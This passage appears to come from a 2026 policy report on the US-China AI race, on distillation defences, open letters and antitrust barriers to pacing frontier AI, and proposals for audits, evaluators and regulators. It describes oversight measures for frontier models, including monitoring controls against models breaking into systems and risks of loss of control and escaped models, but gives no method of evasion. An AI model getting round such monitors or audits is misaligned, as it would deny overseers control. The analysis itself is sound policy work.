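Timing helps to separate the effects of the chip rules from those of the distillation defences. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, before Anthropic's newest defences, and Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale only 11 days after Anthropic described the results of those defences. Much of the work on both models must predate the defences, so the autumn scores are poor evidence that they widened the gap. The two restrictions should also have different effects. A shortage of chips delays training and limits how many customers a company can serve, as happened to Moonshot in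 July. A shortage of good training data from stronger models should mostly weaken reasoning and agentic work, and may not delay a release. Zhipu's reported delay therefore looks like an effect of the chip rules. The first real test of the distillation defences will be the models that Chinese companies train from now on.

### Whether a lead buys safety

A developer that is months ahead can spend some of that time on testing and still finish first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can maintain a higher level of safety when its advantage is larger. A six-month lead over China would be several times longer than OpenAI's training pauses or Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining.

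However, the lead that matters to a company is the one over its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, whose newest model roughly ties with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic would be under much the same pressure even if Moonshot were a year behind. A lead over China helps most when every American developer has to wait, for example during a government review that applies to all of them. The United States could then spend a month or two on testing with little risk that a Chinese company would overtake it.

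American officials have shown little interest in using the American lead to slow down. President Trump cited the lead when he postponed his AI order in May, and David Sacks cited K3 in July as a reason not to slow down. NDTV reports that Trump has since told AI leaders they cannot slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". Officials have given both a comfortable lead and a shrinking one as reasons to hurry, so it is doubtful that a longer lead would persuade them to wait.

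The companies' record is more mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, when it was well ahead, which fits the argument that a lead lets developers be more cautious, but OpenAI paused in August when it thought it had fallen behind. Both companies released new flagship models in November, when Chinese models looked further behind than they had in the summer.

A lead can also give defenders time, even if the leader doesn't slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to Mythos Preview's 56. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview so, judging by that test, defenders had only that long to patch their software before anyone could download a model with similar ability. Slowing distillation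 could have given them more time.

### The distance between internal and public models

Distillation also gives a leading developer a reason to keep its best model to itself. Once a model is on sale, rivals can start distilling it within a day, as MiniMax did. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved users can reach. Restricting access protects a model much better than general availability does, but not completely. aicentral reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials on the day it was announced.

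A developer that withholds a model can still use it for its own research. Its lead can then grow without the public seeing it, and outsiders are least able to examine the models that do most to speed up AI development. Published estimates of the gap largely leave this out. When thezvi estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, he counted from public release dates and excluded the Mythos models. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally before it announced the model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be larger or smaller than the public one.

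Independent researchers who need a model's weights must use open-weight models, and the strongest of these are Chinese. If chip rules and distillation defences slow the progress of those models, the researchers will be studying systems further behind the ones American companies use internally. Developers can partly make up for this by giving outside evaluators internal access, as Anthropic did with METR and OpenAI with Apollo, but only groups the developer approves get that access.

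## Attempts to agree on a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading American developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

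More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

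In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026) points out that the 2023 campaign came from outside the industry, while people who build the models started the new one. The new letter also asked for much less, namely the means to slow down later, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this is why so many could sign. Some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

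### Why nobody would slow down alone

The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. If that is right, discussing a slowdown achieves little without a way to enforce it.

Some of the signatories seem to have been more hopeful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. That would matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back if they expect their rivals to do the same. Anthropic had similarly said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a statement is easy to make, however, and nobody had yet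 tested it.

Opponents cited the economy and competition with China. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could cost many people money even if they had never used a frontier model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed the letter on the day Meta's chief scientist signed it. He argued that delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. Justin Boitano of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies involved, said the rest of the world would not slow down if the United States did.

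A month is short compared with most estimates of China's lag. The objection is stronger against a long American slowdown that China does not join, which is why the signatories had asked for an international effort.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

On September 12 Amodei went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes:

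1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The second step poses a legal problem because competitors may not freely agree to produce less. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

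The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause as per se illegal because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

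A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product, but a developer's lawyer could not count on that.

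The risk depends on how the companies cooperate. The first row of this table draws on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* and the others on Felstead.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Companies share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
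| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can hold back another's products |
| Companies promise each other to pause | High, because a court could call it a limit on output |
| A law requires every company to pause at a set threshold | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The arrangements most likely to hold are among the riskiest under antitrust law. Rivals will trust a joint pause only if it includes firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use any of these to prove that an agreement exists. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the arrangement.

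Companies also have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into new guidance. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution for the lack of cooperation. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing protections for joint research only partly cover pacing agreements.

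By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies' leaders had publicly supported a slower pace, but on Felstead's account of the law, the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, because a company may decide to slow down on its own.

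### Whether the companies need an exemption

Several current and former officials think AI developers don't need a new antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department told companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

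Much of this addresses a different question from Amodei's. The 2014 statement covers technical information, and according to Mondaq it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies may be able to compare safety methods without an exemption, as officials say, but still need one to agree on a limit to their pace, as Amodei says.

Lawyers also disagree about whether companies can legally agree to slow down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies damaged their own case by calling for a slowdown. He says they could have announced that they were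 writing safety procedures together, with delayed releases as a side effect.

Joint safety standards carry their own legal risk. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could break the law in the same way if they agreed on common safeguards and also agreed not to exceed them. An agreement that sets only minimum standards is easier to defend legally and safer for the public, because each company can still compete to do more.

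Other critics distrust the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and David Sacks called it a pretext for building a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

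This objection is hard to separate from the case for a common pace. A rule that delays everyone equally works in Gan's model because it leaves the developers' order unchanged, which also keeps today's leaders in front. A government could reduce this problem by applying the limit only to the strongest models, which would let smaller companies catch up. The leaders would then have less protection from competitors and might be less willing to accept the limit.

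The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill published in July, would create a narrower exemption. It would let companies exchange information or make agreements for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing certain AI security risks, including hidden backdoors, manipulated training data and attempts to reconstruct a model's capabilities. Companies could use it to cooperate against distillation, for example, but would find it harder to justify a general limit on the speed of research under that wording.

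### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so all five leading American developers took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each developer should establish:

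1. **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls.
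4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop or release models. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

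Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by going faster. Audits might make developers spend more on safety research or get more out of it, but in Gan's model, greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so racing developers go faster.

| Change made by every developer | Computing power for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
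| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research gets 10% of computing power instead of 5% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Safety research gets 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Safety research becomes a quarter more productive | 61% | 66% |

In the last case, the risk would have fallen by 12 percentage points, to 63%, if developers had kept their original pace. Because they speed up, it falls by only 9 points, to 66%.

The same figures also support the audits. If developers raised their safety share to 25%, the risk would fall by 21 points, closing 31% of the gap between racing and a common rule. That is slightly more than the 27% closed when one developer slows down alone, and no developer would have to give up its place in the race. The accord doesn't set such a share, though, so the audits would have to lead companies to voluntarily spend five times as much of their computing power on safety.

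Audits can also find faults that have little to do with speed, such as the weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems that let its models reach Hugging Face. Fixing such faults makes a company safer however fast it develops AI. Gan's model leaves them out, and Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well auditing and oversight work.

Auditors could also eventually help enforce a speed limit. Amodei expects developers to agree more easily on standards when permanent evaluators can check who follows them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing a moderate danger hold back only if they can see a rival's progress soon enough. The accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so for now it does little to help rivals see each other's progress.

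### What companies have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the best-documented steps since September. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside groups in November. The accord probably did little to bring about these steps, since both companies had promised to admit such evaluators more than a week before they signed it.

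Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It is delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. These changes go beyond the accord, which would have allowed Anthropic to start on time.

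The evaluators' access and independence are both in dispute. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have withheld some access to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The payment to Accenture is the more serious concern because it gives the firm a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a client.

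### Proposals that would bind every developer

Amodei and OpenAI both say voluntary standards are not enough. A law would cover companies that refuse to cooperate and would largely remove the antitrust problem. The main proposals differ in who could stop a model and what they would have to show to do so.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's safety-case regime | The government | Outside assessors' estimate that a company's risk is above a legal cap |
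| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, but not the outside evaluator | Common tests and independent assessments |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A government agency | Tests by qualified outsiders that show an unacceptable risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles, November | A regulator | Unacceptable risk, or dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |

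In the AI Futures Project's worked example, its regime cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. A cap on risk gives developers a reason to slow down that audits alone do not, because a company whose risk is too high must make its model safer before it can continue. But the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI admits that its own safety cases are less rigorous than those in aviation, and METR and Anthropic could not agree on how close Anthropic's models were to a single threshold. Assessors who had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe would have even less evidence to work from.

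OpenAI's *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would require testing, independent assessment, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards AI that improves itself. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wants these rules to cover only the few well-funded companies at the frontier, and calls for common standards on when development should slow or stop. But an evaluator that cannot block a release can only warn people about it. A warning may be enough when customers or investors would react, but it is least likely to work when a company expects to gain more from the release than it would lose in reputation.

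Anthropic's position has changed several times. In June it proposed that an agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

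By October, Anthropic was circulating a much weaker bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Anthropic said a passage that would have overridden some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

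The word "imminent" could exclude the danger that worries Anthropic most. A model that speeds up AI research may harm nobody when it comes out but make its successors much more dangerous. The developer might already have built those successors by the time a court could call the danger imminent.

Amodei's November principles are stricter still. They would let regulators block training as well as release. They also include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. The proposed wait would be about as long as the time between recent versions of Claude Fable, which came out 84 and 69 days apart.

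Of the proposals, this one comes closest to the common speed limit in Gan's model. It would slow companies less than those numbers suggest, because their staff could keep using older models for research during the wait. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks whether he would support a pause that included every country, since his answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

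Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than any of the companies and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under a ban, regulators would not have to estimate each model's risk, but they would still have to decide which models are superintelligent.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As evidence, they cited warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

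These companies have been sued for opposite reasons. In September, plaintiffs accused developers of illegally slowing down together, and in November, other plaintiffs accused them of illegally continuing development. If the November plaintiffs won, all five companies would have to stop at the same time, so none would fall behind another defendant. The order would not apply to Moonshot, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer.

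Like the June order against Anthropic, the case could also discourage candour, since it turns executives' warnings into evidence against their own companies.

### Talks with China and the problem of verification

Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington on September 24. Asia Times had expected the risks of frontier AI to be near the top of the agenda, but the known result was modest. The White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it does not commit either country to testing its models or developing them more slowly.

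Chinese commentators were suspicious of American calls for restraint. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. China would therefore have to accept a slower pace while it was behind. Amodei argues that without those restrictions, a slowdown could let China overtake the democracies.

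The two governments do share some interests. Mythos worried officials on both sides, and neither government benefits if criminals get a model that can break into banks and power stations in both countries. Each side would concede less by agreeing to test models for that ability than by agreeing to limit the pace of development, because neither would have to give up its competitive position.

Anthropic, quoted by Felstead, says a joint pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Public release dates wouldn't show whether a company had paused, because it could stop releasing models and continue to train them. Inspectors would need to know what a developer is using its chips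 for and which models its researchers use.

Embedded evaluators could collect some of this information inside American companies, where they already have partial access. China and the United States have no equivalent arrangement with each other, and creating one would require each to let foreigners inspect work it considers vital to national security. Gan notes that even when everyone else obeys a common rule, a developer can improve its chance of winning by secretly moving ahead. A hidden training run also becomes more valuable as other developers comply more fully.
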